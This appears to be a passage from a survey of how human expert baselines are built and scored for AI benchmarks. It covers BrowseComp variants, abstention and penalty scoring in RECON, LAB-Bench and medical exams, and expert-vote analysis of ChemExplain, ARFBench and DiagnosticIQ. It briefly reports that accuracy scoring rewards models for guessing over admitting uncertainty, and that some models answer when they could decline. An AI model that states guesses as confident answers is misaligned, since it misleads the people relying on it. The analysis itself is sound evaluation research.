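The human test was meant to rule out the possibility that the new questions were simply harder. People solved almost the same share of each set, and the builders assume that prior knowledge doesn't help people on either. The builders conclude that the two sets are equally hard to search and that the models' scores fell because they could no longer rely on prior knowledge.

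How well the human rates support this depends on the missing sample size. The rounded percentages could come from as few as three successes in ten attempts and four in 13. For larger samples, the 95% interval for the true difference would be roughly as follows.

| Attempts on each set | Human rate on new questions minus rate on old ones |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | −22 to +24 points |
| 100 | −12 to +14 points |
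| 300 | −6 to +8 points |

With 100 attempts on each set, people's true solve rate could be as much as 12 points lower on the new questions. That is less than half of the models' average drop in points, but people start from only 30%, so they would lose 40% of their solutions, close to the models' 44%. With 300 attempts, the worst case would be a loss of about a fifth, and the match between people's scores on the two sets would be much better evidence. The intervals also treat every attempt as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few annotators made most of the attempts.

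Testing the models without tools gives more direct evidence. All of them scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. On a subset of BrowseComp, six models each answered between 19.7% and 44.5% of the questions from memory in at least one of four attempts. These figures allow an estimate of how much of the drop comes from answers the models already knew. If a model with search solves every question it can answer from memory, its score on the remaining BrowseComp questions would be the fourth column below.

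| Model | Answered from memory | BrowseComp with search | BrowseComp questions not known | LiveBrowseComp with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 29% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 50% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 58% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 50% | 38.3% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 48% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 51% | 30.5% |

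Remembered answers account for almost the entire drop for MiniMax M2.5 and between about 30% and 50% of the drop for the other five models.

Partial knowledge may explain much of the rest. A model that can't name the answer may still know which people or places fit the clues, which helps it decide where to search. The builders found that more than half of the models' search queries contained key information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page. When they removed all the documents supporting the right answers from a closed collection, the six models' average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% from memory alone, so failed searches often led the models to abandon answers they could have given.

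But the new pages may also be harder for the models' tools to find or read. Every model used the same search service, which returned at most ten results at a time, and a separate program that summarised pages. If the search service covers recent, obscure pages poorly, the models' scores would fall even if people with an ordinary search engine did equally well on both sets.

Questions that are equally hard for people aren't necessarily equally hard for models. On HyperBrowseComp, people solved 15 questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, but only eight were the same. The difference is larger on K-BrowseComp, which has a human-written set of questions and a second set that an AI agent wrote and Lee and colleagues filtered against two models. The AI-written set was easier for people but harder for GPT-5.5. People solved eight of 30 questions from the AI-written set and one of 30 from the human-written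 set, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 and 15, respectively. Lee and colleagues consider the samples too small to rank the two sets precisely, but a filter that keeps questions models fail could easily produce this pattern.

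## Letting people abstain: RECON, LAB-Bench and examination research

People sometimes leave a question unanswered because they run out of time, but they also decline questions they have hardly started. If the answer sheet has a single box for both, the benchmark builder can't tell why someone declined.

### Reasons for declining

| Why the expert declined | What follows for the question | What the builder can do |
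| --- | --- | --- |
| It lies outside their field | Nothing | Give it to someone in the right field |
| It is in their field, but they don't know the answer | It is probably hard | Keep it and count it as unsolved |
| It looks faulty | Its key or wording may be wrong | Recheck it before scoring anyone on it |

Five chemists might decline a question about Roman law that a legal historian would find easy. If five legal historians decline it, the question is either hard or faulty, and only they can say which they think it is.

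Some projects deal with the first reason separately. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators compared questions that people and models had asked about research papers. Annotators could skip a paper that was entirely outside their field, and it then went to someone else. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, matched its baseline experts to subfields before they started.

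Matching doesn't always separate the first two reasons, because harder questions often need narrower expertise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who graded answers were told to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge confidently. They abstained more often as the questions got harder. That could mean that more questions lay outside their specialties, or that they were less sure within them.

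The best evidence for recording suspected faults separately comes from *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), a benchmark of 1,604 questions about long fictional case files. To check it, three engineering students answered each of 200 questions without seeing the answer key. They could say they were unsure, and they separately marked whether a question was ambiguous.

The majority agreed with the answer key on 173 questions, contradicted it on eight and was unsure on 19. Other students then reworked the 27 questions on which the majority had disagreed or been unsure. They found no wrong keys, but seven of the questions were unclear or had a reasonable alternative answer. Five of those seven were among the 19 "unsure" questions. The other 14 "unsure" questions were sound, but the first group had failed to solve them.

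At least two of the three students had marked each of eight other questions as ambiguous. A builder who rechecked only those eight would have missed all seven, so both kinds of doubt are worth following up. But treating every "unsure" as a sign of a fault would have been wrong about three times out of four.

### Two denominators

Accuracy over all questions is coverage (the share attempted) multiplied by selective accuracy (the share of attempts that are correct). Selective accuracy is undefined for someone who declines every question. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) calls it "answered accuracy", and many papers in biology call it "precision".

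Suppose an expert attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. Their selective accuracy is 50% and their accuracy is 30%. A model that answers all 100 and gets 45 right scores 45% on both measures, which is five points below the expert on selective accuracy and 15 points above on accuracy.

Neither comparison is fair. The first tests the model on 40 questions that the expert avoided, and the second counts those 40 as failures for the expert, who may have declined some of them for good reasons. The fair comparison scores the model on the same 60 questions. Its total of 45 doesn't determine the result:

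| | On the expert's 60 | On the other 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 30 right (50%) | declined | 30 |
| Model, first possibility | 27 right (45%) | 18 right | 45 |
| Model, second possibility | 36 right (60%) | 9 right | 45 |

If a builder publishes only totals, readers cannot tell these two cases apart, so the results for each question need to be available.

Even this comparison favours the expert somewhat, because the expert chose which 60 questions to answer and presumably skipped the ones that seemed hardest. A model might also do better if it could choose its questions.

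An expert's accuracy also depends on why they declined questions. Suppose 20 of the expert's 40 declined questions were outside their field, 15 were ones they couldn't answer and five looked faulty. If the 20 go to other experts, this expert's accuracy becomes 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If a recheck then confirms that the five are faulty and the builder removes them, it becomes 30 out of 75, or 40%. The expert's selective accuracy remains 50% in both cases.

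### Making wrong answers cost something

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives people and models no reason to decline, since a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two models that are identical except that one guesses when unsure, while the other says it is unsure. The model that guesses scores higher on most current benchmarks, and they argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

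Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t along with the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone who has a chance p of being right can then expect to score

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is smaller. If someone's confidence is accurate, answering therefore raises their expected score only when that confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2.

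The rule gives different results for the expert and the model above, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expert: 30 right, 30 wrong | Model: 45 right, 55 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| 16.7% | 0.2 | 24 | 34 |
| 37.5% | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −10 |

The model gave 40 more answers than the expert, with 15 more right and 25 more wrong. Since 15 out of 40 is 37.5%, the extra answers are worth having if the threshold for answering is below 37.5% and harmful if it is above. The threshold should depend on how harmful a wrong answer would be in practice.

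These scores assume that nobody changes their behaviour, but a sensible expert would decline more questions at a higher threshold. The builder therefore has to announce the rule before the test rather than apply it to old answers. Models, however, don't automatically adapt to the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new one.

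High thresholds also need very reliable answer keys. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the threshold is 90%, a perfect model that answers all 100 questions earns 95 points and loses 9 for each of the five faulty questions, for a total of 50. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, the organisers' estimate for disputed keys on Humanity's Last Exam, the same model would lose more points than it earns and would do better to decline every question. This happens whenever the share of wrong keys exceeds 1 − t.

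Examiners have long used a special case called *formula scoring*. On a question with k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/k, the chance of guessing correctly. Blind guessing gains nothing on average, but anyone who can rule out one option should guess. The Dutch progress test for medical students has used penalties ranging from 0.25 points on five-option questions to a full point on two-option questions, according to *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*.

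### RECON: people and models with the same evidence

RECON applies formula scoring to its single-answer questions, which have six options and a penalty of 0.2 for each wrong answer. A program generates the facts and answer key for each criminal, medical or financial case, and a language model turns the facts into a case file of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Many questions ask what changes if a piece of evidence turns out to be invalid, or what would have happened if investigators had found something earlier.

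People can't easily read such a file for every question, so for the human baseline Moharir and colleagues chose 60 questions and prepared a packet of about 12 entries for each, including the relevant ones and some misleading ones. Three annotators answered each question independently and could decline any question. They were unpaid undergraduate engineering students, so the result is a baseline for educated volunteers rather than for detectives, doctors or accountants. They took about nine minutes per question and about nine hours each, which suggests the same three students answered all 60.

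The students' majority answer was right on 38 of the 60 questions (63.3%). With the same packets, GPT-5.1 got 28 right (46.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 25 (41.7%). The students declined seven questions by majority vote, so their coverage was 88%. They got 38 of the remaining 53 right, a selective accuracy of 72%.

Moharir and colleagues don't report how often the models declined these 60 questions. GPT-5.1 would have had to decline 21 of them to match the students' selective accuracy. It declined only 13.6% of questions when it had to read the full case files, so the students were probably ahead on both measures.

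The 16.6-point lead is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval from about −1 to +34 points, though comparing the answers question by question could narrow it. The students also had the advantage of voting, which can correct one person's mistake, while each model answered alone. Both models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

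Coverage and selective accuracy both fell on the harder questions. On ten questions about simple facts and their timing, the students answered all ten and got eight right, spending about three minutes on each. On ten questions about what would have happened under other circumstances, they declined two and got four of the other eight right, although they spent about 15 minutes on each.

Reviewers later checked the 22 questions that the majority had missed or declined. They attributed 19 to the students and judged three ambiguous. Without those three, the human score would be 67%. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used a similar check. Four people answered each question, and a reviewer marked each mismatch with the answer key as either a human error or a problem with the question or key. On the 136 questions in the final benchmark, the reviewers attributed all 50 mismatches to human error. But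 the builders had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, which probably eliminated most of the faulty ones.

The two denominators also affect how models compare on RECON's main test. With the full case files, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly tied in accuracy, at 22.4% and 20.3%. But Gemini declined 37.6% of the questions, so its selective accuracy was 36%, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1. On RECON's own score, which includes penalties and partial credit, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be due to chance.

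That score has no penalty for wrong answers to questions that require a whole number or a short written answer, which make up about 31% of the benchmark. Although models are instructed not to guess, a guess on these questions can only help, which weakens the reason to decline.

### LAB-Bench and the "insufficient information" option

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical biology tasks, gave people and models the extra option of answering that there was insufficient information. Its LitQA2 section has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract.

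In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used LitQA2 to compare people with PaperQA2, their system for searching the literature. The participants held or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tool and earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on performance.

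| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | about 92% | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| PaperQA2 | 78% | 85.2% | 66.0% |

PaperQA2 was clearly ahead of the people on selective accuracy, which is why the title says "superhuman". The difference in accuracy was well within chance. PaperQA2 declined more than twice as often as the people did and gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with their 24. Under the penalty rule, it would outscore them at any threshold above about 13%, so it was the better choice unless the penalty for wrong answers was very small.

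However, Skarlinski and colleagues paid the participants to get as many questions right as possible, which gave them little reason to avoid wrong answers. If a wrong answer was penalized no more than a declined one, guessing was the sensible strategy. The participants' selective accuracy might have been higher with a penalty. Some of the questions were also deliberately unanswerable, so someone who chose "insufficient information" could have meant that nobody could answer the question or only that they hadn't found the paper.

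On four other parts of LAB-Bench, experts led the models on both measures. These cover biological databases, DNA and protein sequences, laboratory protocols and the planning of molecular cloning, in which researchers copy and combine pieces of DNA. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gives the averages:

| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
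| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% |

Neither accuracy nor selective accuracy is enough on its own to compare these models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar accuracy, but GPT-4o gave about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions and Claude about 22. Claude and the much newer GPT-5.4 had similar selective accuracy, but GPT-5.4 answered about 50% more questions. This difference is clearest on the database questions, where both models were right on about half of their attempts, but Claude attempted only 25% of the questions and GPT-5.4 attempted 74%.

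Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have since passed the human score on the cloning questions, but caution that the human evaluation there had limitations. Their successor benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, and models score 26 to 46 points lower on it than on comparable parts of the original.

LABBench2 mostly replaces multiple choice with open answers, which makes lucky guesses rare. But it describes no option to decline, so its scores don't distinguish a model that invents an answer from one that admits it has none. It also reports no human baseline. Models can still guess when the questions are open. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports that GPT-5.4, given 91 LitQA2 questions in open form and no access to the literature, answered all of them although it could have declined, and got only 17.6% right. With web search, it declined 7.7% of the questions and got 76.2%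 of the rest right.

Models sometimes decline to answer when a question lacks the data needed to answer it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to 18 data-analysis tasks and ran them with three Claude models. The models never chose it when the data were intact. When the researchers removed the data needed for the answer, the models chose it in 57% of runs and answered anyway in the rest. An expert baseline could include a few unanswerable questions to check whether people use the option to decline when they should.

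### What medical examinations show about willingness to guess

Two people who know the same amount may decline different numbers of questions because one is more cautious. Medical schools have studied this for decades. The best experiment is in *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015), which split a test of 200 true/false questions into two halves of similar difficulty. In one half, 337 Dutch radiology trainees could answer "don't know" and lost a point for each wrong answer. In the other, they had to answer every question and lost nothing for wrong answers. The trainees were randomly assigned to two groups, and the half that allowed "don't know" for one group required answers from the other.

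Scores on the forced half served as the measure of knowledge. Background differences, almost entirely length of training, explained 33% of the variation in scores on the half with penalties. Knowledge explained another 27%, and use of the "don't know" option another 8%. That 8% reflects caution or self-assessment, so it should not affect scores on a test meant to measure only knowledge.

The effect on an individual could be large. Among men with the same knowledge and training, declining ten more questions out of 100 went with a score about four points lower; among women, it was about 2.5 points lower. If the examinees had known nothing about the questions they declined, declining would not have changed their scores on average, since a guess on a true/false question is as likely to lose a point as to gain one. A four-point loss is roughly what one would expect if the men could have answered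 70% of the declined questions correctly.

Women declined about three percentage points more often than men with similar knowledge, but they were better at choosing which questions to decline, so neither sex was at a disadvantage overall. People with more knowledge lost more by declining, presumably because their guesses would have been better.

The option to decline also made scores more *reliable*, meaning that the questions ranked people more consistently. The usual measure of reliability, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without it. In most of the comparisons, a test that required an answer to every question would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be as reliable. Ravesloot and colleagues therefore describe the choice as one between random error from guessing and bias from differences in caution. The bias may be the bigger problem for a benchmark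 with only a few experts, since adding questions won't correct for experts who happen to be unusually cautious.

A much larger, non-experimental study found a similar pattern. Dutch medical schools replaced a test that had a "don't know" option with one that didn't. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students who took both. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who left more questions blank generally did better on the new one.

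Students with different knowledge can get equal scores. In an invented example, two students take a test of 200 questions with four options each and lose a third of a point for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score | Right if forced to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student A | 125 | 75 | 0 | 100 | 125 |
| Student B, who would guess blindly | 110 | 30 | 60 | 100 | about 125 |
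| Student B, who knows something about the blanks | 110 | 30 | 60 | 100 | perhaps 140 |

If the blanks reflected a complete lack of knowledge, B would get the same result as A when forced to answer. Students with many blanks tended to do better on the new test, which suggests that they had declined questions they partly knew.

The effect was strongest in the first year of study and about half as large in the fifth. It also varied between groups of students, and within most fifth-year groups, those who had left more blanks did worse on the new test. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that experienced students learn to use the option strategically, but they had no direct measure of strategy or caution. Unlike the old test, the new one also adjusted its difficulty to each student and didn't let students move freely between questions.

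For an AI benchmark, this means an expert's coverage depends partly on temperament, as does any accuracy score that counts declined questions as wrong. A penalty doesn't remove the effect, because people react to the same penalty differently. Benchmark builders could reduce it by asking everyone who declines for a best guess and recording that separately. They could then calculate both a forced score, which includes the guesses, and a selective score, which doesn't, and compare a person and a model on questions that either had declined.

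Asking for confidence with every answer provides more information than only letting people decline. The baseline experts for *SciPredict* gave an answer, an explanation and their confidence for each question. A benchmark builder can use such records to calculate coverage and selective accuracy at any confidence threshold without testing anyone again. Van Wijk and colleagues recommend considering a similar system for medical students, in which the score depends on stated certainty. But they warn that cautious students tend to understate how sure they are, so a fixed threshold would still count some of their good answers as declined.

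## What expert accuracy shows about a benchmark: ChemExplain, ARFBench and DiagnosticIQ

Even when experts answer every question, their average accuracy depends both on how hard the sound questions are and on how many questions are faulty. Let

- e be the share of faulty questions,
- p be the experts' accuracy on the sound questions, and
- q be the rate at which their answers match the key of a faulty one.

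The observed accuracy is then

A = (1 − e)p + eq

Two different tests could both have an expert baseline of 60%. In the first, no question is faulty, and p, the experts' accuracy on sound questions, is 60%. In the second, 20% of the questions are faulty and experts match a faulty key only 5% of the time, so 0.8p + 0.01 = 0.60 and p is about 74%. The sound questions in the second test are therefore easier for experts than the baseline suggests.

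The average does limit the faulty share. Because p can't exceed 100%, e can't exceed (1 − A)/(1 − q). If experts never match a faulty key, an accuracy of 95% allows at most 5% faulty questions, while an accuracy of 60% allows up to 40%. A high expert score is therefore good evidence that the keys are sound, but a low score doesn't show whether they are. The limit is higher for ambiguous questions. If experts match half of those keys by choosing one of two defensible answers, a score of 95% allows up to 10%.

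Individual answers can show which of the two tests the 60% average describes. Suppose eight experts answer every question, make mistakes independently and find all the sound questions equally hard.

| Experts who choose the key | No faulty questions, p = 60% | 20% faulty, p = 74% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or 8 | 11% of questions | 27% |
| 5 or 6 | 49% | 43% |
| 2 to 4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0 or 1 | 1% | 19% |

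On the second test, about one question in five gets at most one vote for the answer marked correct, compared with one in a hundred on the first. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a low count doesn't prove that a question is faulty, but it shows which questions to recheck.

### ChemExplain: votes for the key

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,180 multiple-choice questions based on 383 chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect and offers four explanations, each based on a different feature of the drawing. The correct answer is the explanation given in the source paper. One language model wrote the questions and another screened them for ambiguity and other faults. The team did not filter the questions by whether models could answer them.

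Eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 of the questions, which they answered before seeing any text from the source papers. Their votes make it very unlikely that more than a quarter of the questions are faulty, although the average alone would allow it. The last column shows what to expect if all eight made mistakes independently at the average rate.

| Experts who chose the key | Questions | Share | Expected share |
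| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 7 | 100 | 16.7% | 24.3% |
| 6 | 210 | 35.0% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 204 | 34.0% | 22.6% |
| 4 or fewer | 36 | 6.0% | 13.9% |

At least five experts chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the questions, but if their errors were independent, the figure would be 86%. This is surprising because most complications, including faulty keys and ordinary differences in difficulty, would push the figure below 86% by adding questions with few votes for the keyed answer. For example, if experts had a 90% chance of choosing the keyed answer on half of the questions and a 57% chance on the other half, their average would be the same, but a majority would choose it on only about 75% of the questions.

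Specialisation could explain it. Chen and colleagues report that one of the eight experts scored 94.1% on questions within his field and 42.3% on the rest. If every question fell within the fields of five experts and outside those of the other three, and all eight had these success rates, their average accuracy would be 75% and a majority would choose the keyed answer on 94% of the questions. But this explanation requires the experts' fields to cover the subject very evenly, and the rates come from a single person.

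The same counts show that few, if any, of the questions can be like the earlier octahedron one, where every expert rejects the key. The 36 questions in the bottom row average 73.3%, which means they received about 138 votes for the key in total, or nearly four each, so at most two of them can have received none.

Chen and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. If one of the other options were as good as the key, the experts who missed the key should tend to agree on that option. On the 414 questions that two or three experts missed, they chose different options in 321 cases. Random picks among the three wrong options would produce the same number, if "different" means that they didn't all choose the same one:

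210 × 2/3 + 204 × 8/9 = 321

The count therefore shows no sign that many questions have a rival answer. All the dissenters could have chosen the same rival answer on about 20 of the 414 questions without it showing up in this count, so a few ambiguous questions may remain. The experts could also have made the same mistake as the source paper, which no count of votes would reveal.

### Which accuracy counts as the experts' score?

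The 4,800 answers from the eight chemists yield several different expert scores.

| Measure | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Worst expert | 68.3% |
| Average expert | 73.3% |
| Best expert | 80.0% |
| Key chosen by at least five of eight | 94.0% |
| Key chosen more often than any other option | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4, which is no longer a leading model, scored 76.7% on the same questions. That is above the average expert, below the best one and far below the group's vote. Other benchmarks differ in which of these human scores they publish. HellaSwag reports a majority vote, while MedXpertQA reports an average over individuals, so their human scores would not be comparable even if their questions were similar.

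The average expert score also mixes specialists with people outside their field. The chemist who scored 94.1% in his field and 42.3% outside it works on organic and medicinal chemistry, and he judged 340 of the 600 questions to be in that area. GPT-5.4 scored 70.6% on those 340 and 84.6% on the other 260. The chemist classified the questions while answering them, so he may have placed some that he found difficult outside his field. But the model did better on the questions he placed outside, so they weren't simply the hard ones.

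Builders can avoid this mixture by giving people only questions from their own field, as *SciPredict* did. The benchmark's 405 tasks on predicting experimental results cover 33 subfields, and three quarters of the baseline experts had doctorates. The experts still scored about 20%. Random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks alone would give an overall score of 10% to 13%.

The experts were specialists in the right fields, so the low score probably has another cause. They also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable. Models also did better on the tasks the experts rated as predictable, so the ratings reflect something about the tasks and not just each expert's confidence. For many tasks, the answer key may correctly record what happened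 in the laboratory even though nobody could have worked it out from the description.

### What a filter would have done to ChemExplain

The published votes also show how adversarial filtering would have changed the expert baseline. GPT-5.4 missed 140 of the 600 questions. If the builders had kept only those, the results would have been as follows.

| | All 600 questions | The 140 that GPT-5.4 missed |
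| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Average expert | 73.3% | about 69% |
| Questions without a majority for the key | 6.0% | 10.7% |

The filter would have turned a small lead for the model into a lead of about 69 points for the experts, although nobody's answers had changed. On a new run, the model would score somewhat above zero because of sampling noise, but the experts would almost certainly still look far better. A benchmark with low scores for its reference models and a high expert baseline may therefore show mainly that people and models make different mistakes.

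The expert average would fall only slightly because the model's failures barely predict which questions experts will miss. The organic chemist, for example, answered 71.4% of the 140 questions correctly, almost the same as his overall 71.7%. The share of questions without a majority of experts agreeing with the answer key would nearly double, but most of the remaining questions would still look sound. This is much better than what audits found in Humanity's Last Exam, probably in part because few questions were faulty before filtering.

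### ARFBench: people and models miss different questions

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs from real software failures at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring tools. A question might ask when an unusual pattern began or whether two measurements are related. Four Datadog researchers answered 188 of the questions. The two who were specialists in software monitoring averaged 72.7%, and the other two averaged 69.7%. With only two people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that specialist knowledge helps much on these questions.

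GPT-5 scored 62.7% on all 750 questions, ten points below the specialists. On the 188 questions that people had answered, it missed 58 and scored 69.1%, which narrows the gap to less than four points. Those questions were apparently easier for the model than the benchmark as a whole.

The overlap in errors is more informative than the averages:

| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
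| At least one specialist right | 119 | 46 | 165 |
| Both specialists wrong | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 130 | 58 | 188 |

At least one specialist solved 46 of the 58 questions that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 solved 11 of the 23 that both specialists missed. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are answerable. The 46 are good evidence for this, but the 11 are weaker, because random guessing would match the answer key on about six of the 23. In addition, a vision-language model proposed the answers in the key, using the graphs and the engineers' discussions of each failure, and the builders then corrected them by hand. If some of that model's mistakes remained, GPT-5 might repeat them and be marked correct. An audit could start with the 12 questions that GPT-5 and both specialists missed, then check these 11.

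Xie and colleagues also combined a specialist with a model. If a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either gave it, the pair would score 87.2%, which Xie and colleagues call a "superhuman frontier". But the same judge choosing between the two specialists' answers would score 87.8% (165 out of 188). The improvement may therefore come from having two attempts at each question rather than from pairing a specialist with a model.

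### DiagnosticIQ: twelve questions that every practitioner missed

The results in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. The benchmark has 6,690 questions generated from 118 rules for maintaining equipment such as chillers, pumps and air-handling units. Each rule describes a set of sensor readings and lists the faults or actions a technician should consider. A typical question gives the readings and asks for the most likely explanation. The correct option comes from that rule's list, and the wrong ones from the lists of dissimilar rules.

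Nine engineering practitioners each answered 40 questions with four options. They averaged 45.0%, and on 12 questions none of them chose the answer marked correct. If they had made mistakes independently at the average rate, all nine would miss a given question about 0.5% of the time (0.55⁹), so this would rarely happen even once in 40 questions. Even nine people guessing at random would all miss only about three. The practitioners must therefore have found other options more convincing on many of the 12.

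They also tended to find the same options convincing. On average, two practitioners gave the same answer 55.4% of the time. Let r be the share of cases in which both were right. Because their average accuracy was 45%, the share in which both were wrong must be r + 10%. The published counts of correct answers put r between 27.5% and 37.5%. When both were wrong, they therefore chose the same wrong option at a rate of

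(55.4 − r) / (r + 10)

with r in percentage points. This is between 38% and 74%, while random picks would coincide 33% of the time. In ChemExplain, by contrast, wrong answers were as scattered as random ones.

When practitioners agree on an option marked wrong, they may share a misconception, or the answer key may be faulty. The people who wrote the rules had labelled all 12 questions "Entry-Level", which makes it stranger that no practitioner chose the key's answer. However, the top model matched the key on 10 of the 12, and the 29 models averaged 61% on them, slightly more than their 56% on all 40 questions. De Silva and colleagues conclude that frontier models have some of the specialist knowledge that the practitioners lacked.

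The models' success makes random errors in the answer keys unlikely, since models would match such errors only by chance, but it doesn't show that the models diagnosed the faults. In a separate test, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the sensor conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added "None of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on the benchmark, still chose the original answer 63% of the time. It may have recognised the type of rule and recalled the answer that usually goes with it.

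Similar wording could also help a model find the correct answer. A program that just picks the option closest in meaning to the question scores 41.4% on the full benchmark, not far below the practitioners' average on their 40 questions. But similar wording probably isn't the main explanation for the best models' scores, because hiding the words that a question shared with only one option lowered the four leading models' scores by about two points.

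Some of the options also look doubtful. One published example lists both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt". In another, the readings come from a pump whose motor should be changing speed, and the answer marked correct is badly calibrated pressure sensors. An expert rating a model's explanation commented that the motor drive or control system might be in manual mode, or that the control system might have failed. Neither possibility was among the options, so the marked answer may still have been the best of the four.

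The practitioners' experience doesn't settle the question either. The four who reported working directly with chillers or air-handling units scored 41.9%, while the other five scored 47.5%. De Silva and colleagues take this to mean that the questions require more specialised knowledge than people gain by working with the equipment. But experience also wouldn't help if the keys were arbitrary. None of the nine had the professional certifications held by the people who wrote the rules. Certified specialists could answer the 12 questions without seeing the keys. The practitioners probably lacked the knowledge if the specialists chose the keyed answers, but the keys would need correcting if the specialists agreed with the practitioners.

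### How far a small panel can be trusted

An expert average would change if other people took the test or if they answered other questions. For n people who each answer the same m questions, its variance is

V = V₁/n + V₂/m + V₃/(nm)

where V₁ measures how much people differ in ability, V₂ how much questions differ in difficulty, and V₃ everything else, such as lucky guesses. Adding questions does nothing to reduce the first term. ChemExplain's eight experts each answered 600 questions, and their scores still ranged from 68.3% to 80.0%.

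On DiagnosticIQ, the nine people averaged 45.0%, and their scores had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so the choice of people alone gives a 95% margin of about 10 points. The choice of 40 questions adds roughly as much again. Treating all 360 answers as independent would give a margin of only about 5 points. ARFBench had only two specialists, too few to estimate how much specialists differ.

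Builders sometimes also report the best expert's score, to show what a very capable person can do. This score is partly luck, especially on a short test. If all nine practitioners had a true accuracy of 45%, the best of them could still be expected to score up to about 57% on 40 questions. The actual best score was 67.5%, so the practitioners probably did differ in ability, but that person would likely score lower on a new set. With ChemExplain's 600 questions, luck would add less than three points to the best score among eight equally good experts. A builder could avoid the problem by choosing the best expert on one half of the questions and reporting that person's score on the other half.

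Experts can also score low because they stop trying. Xie and colleagues found that their experts often misread fine details or instructions, and they suspect this was partly because the task was tedious and lacked interactive graphs. Participants had to score at least 90% on 16 practice questions, which shows that they understood the task at the start but not that they stayed attentive through 188 questions. The DiagnosticIQ practitioners were volunteers who answered all 40 questions in a single session without looking anything up. Comparing accuracy early and late in a session would help detect fatigue, provided that each person gets the questions in a different order.

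### What builders should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for AI developers who test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its requirements for human baselines would suit other benchmarks too. A report should describe

- who the participants were and how the developer recruited them,
- how well they performed, and how their test differed from the model's, and
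- how the developer elicited their performance.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

The first requirement addresses a problem that McCaslin and colleagues raise, citing Wei and colleagues (2025). Model reports may claim a score above the human average without defining the level of expertise behind that average. This can matter a lot, since the same chemist could supply a baseline of 94% or 42% in ChemExplain. The second requirement covers differences that are easy to overlook. For example, ChemExplain's models answered each question three times and were scored on the majority answer, while each expert's score came from a single attempt.

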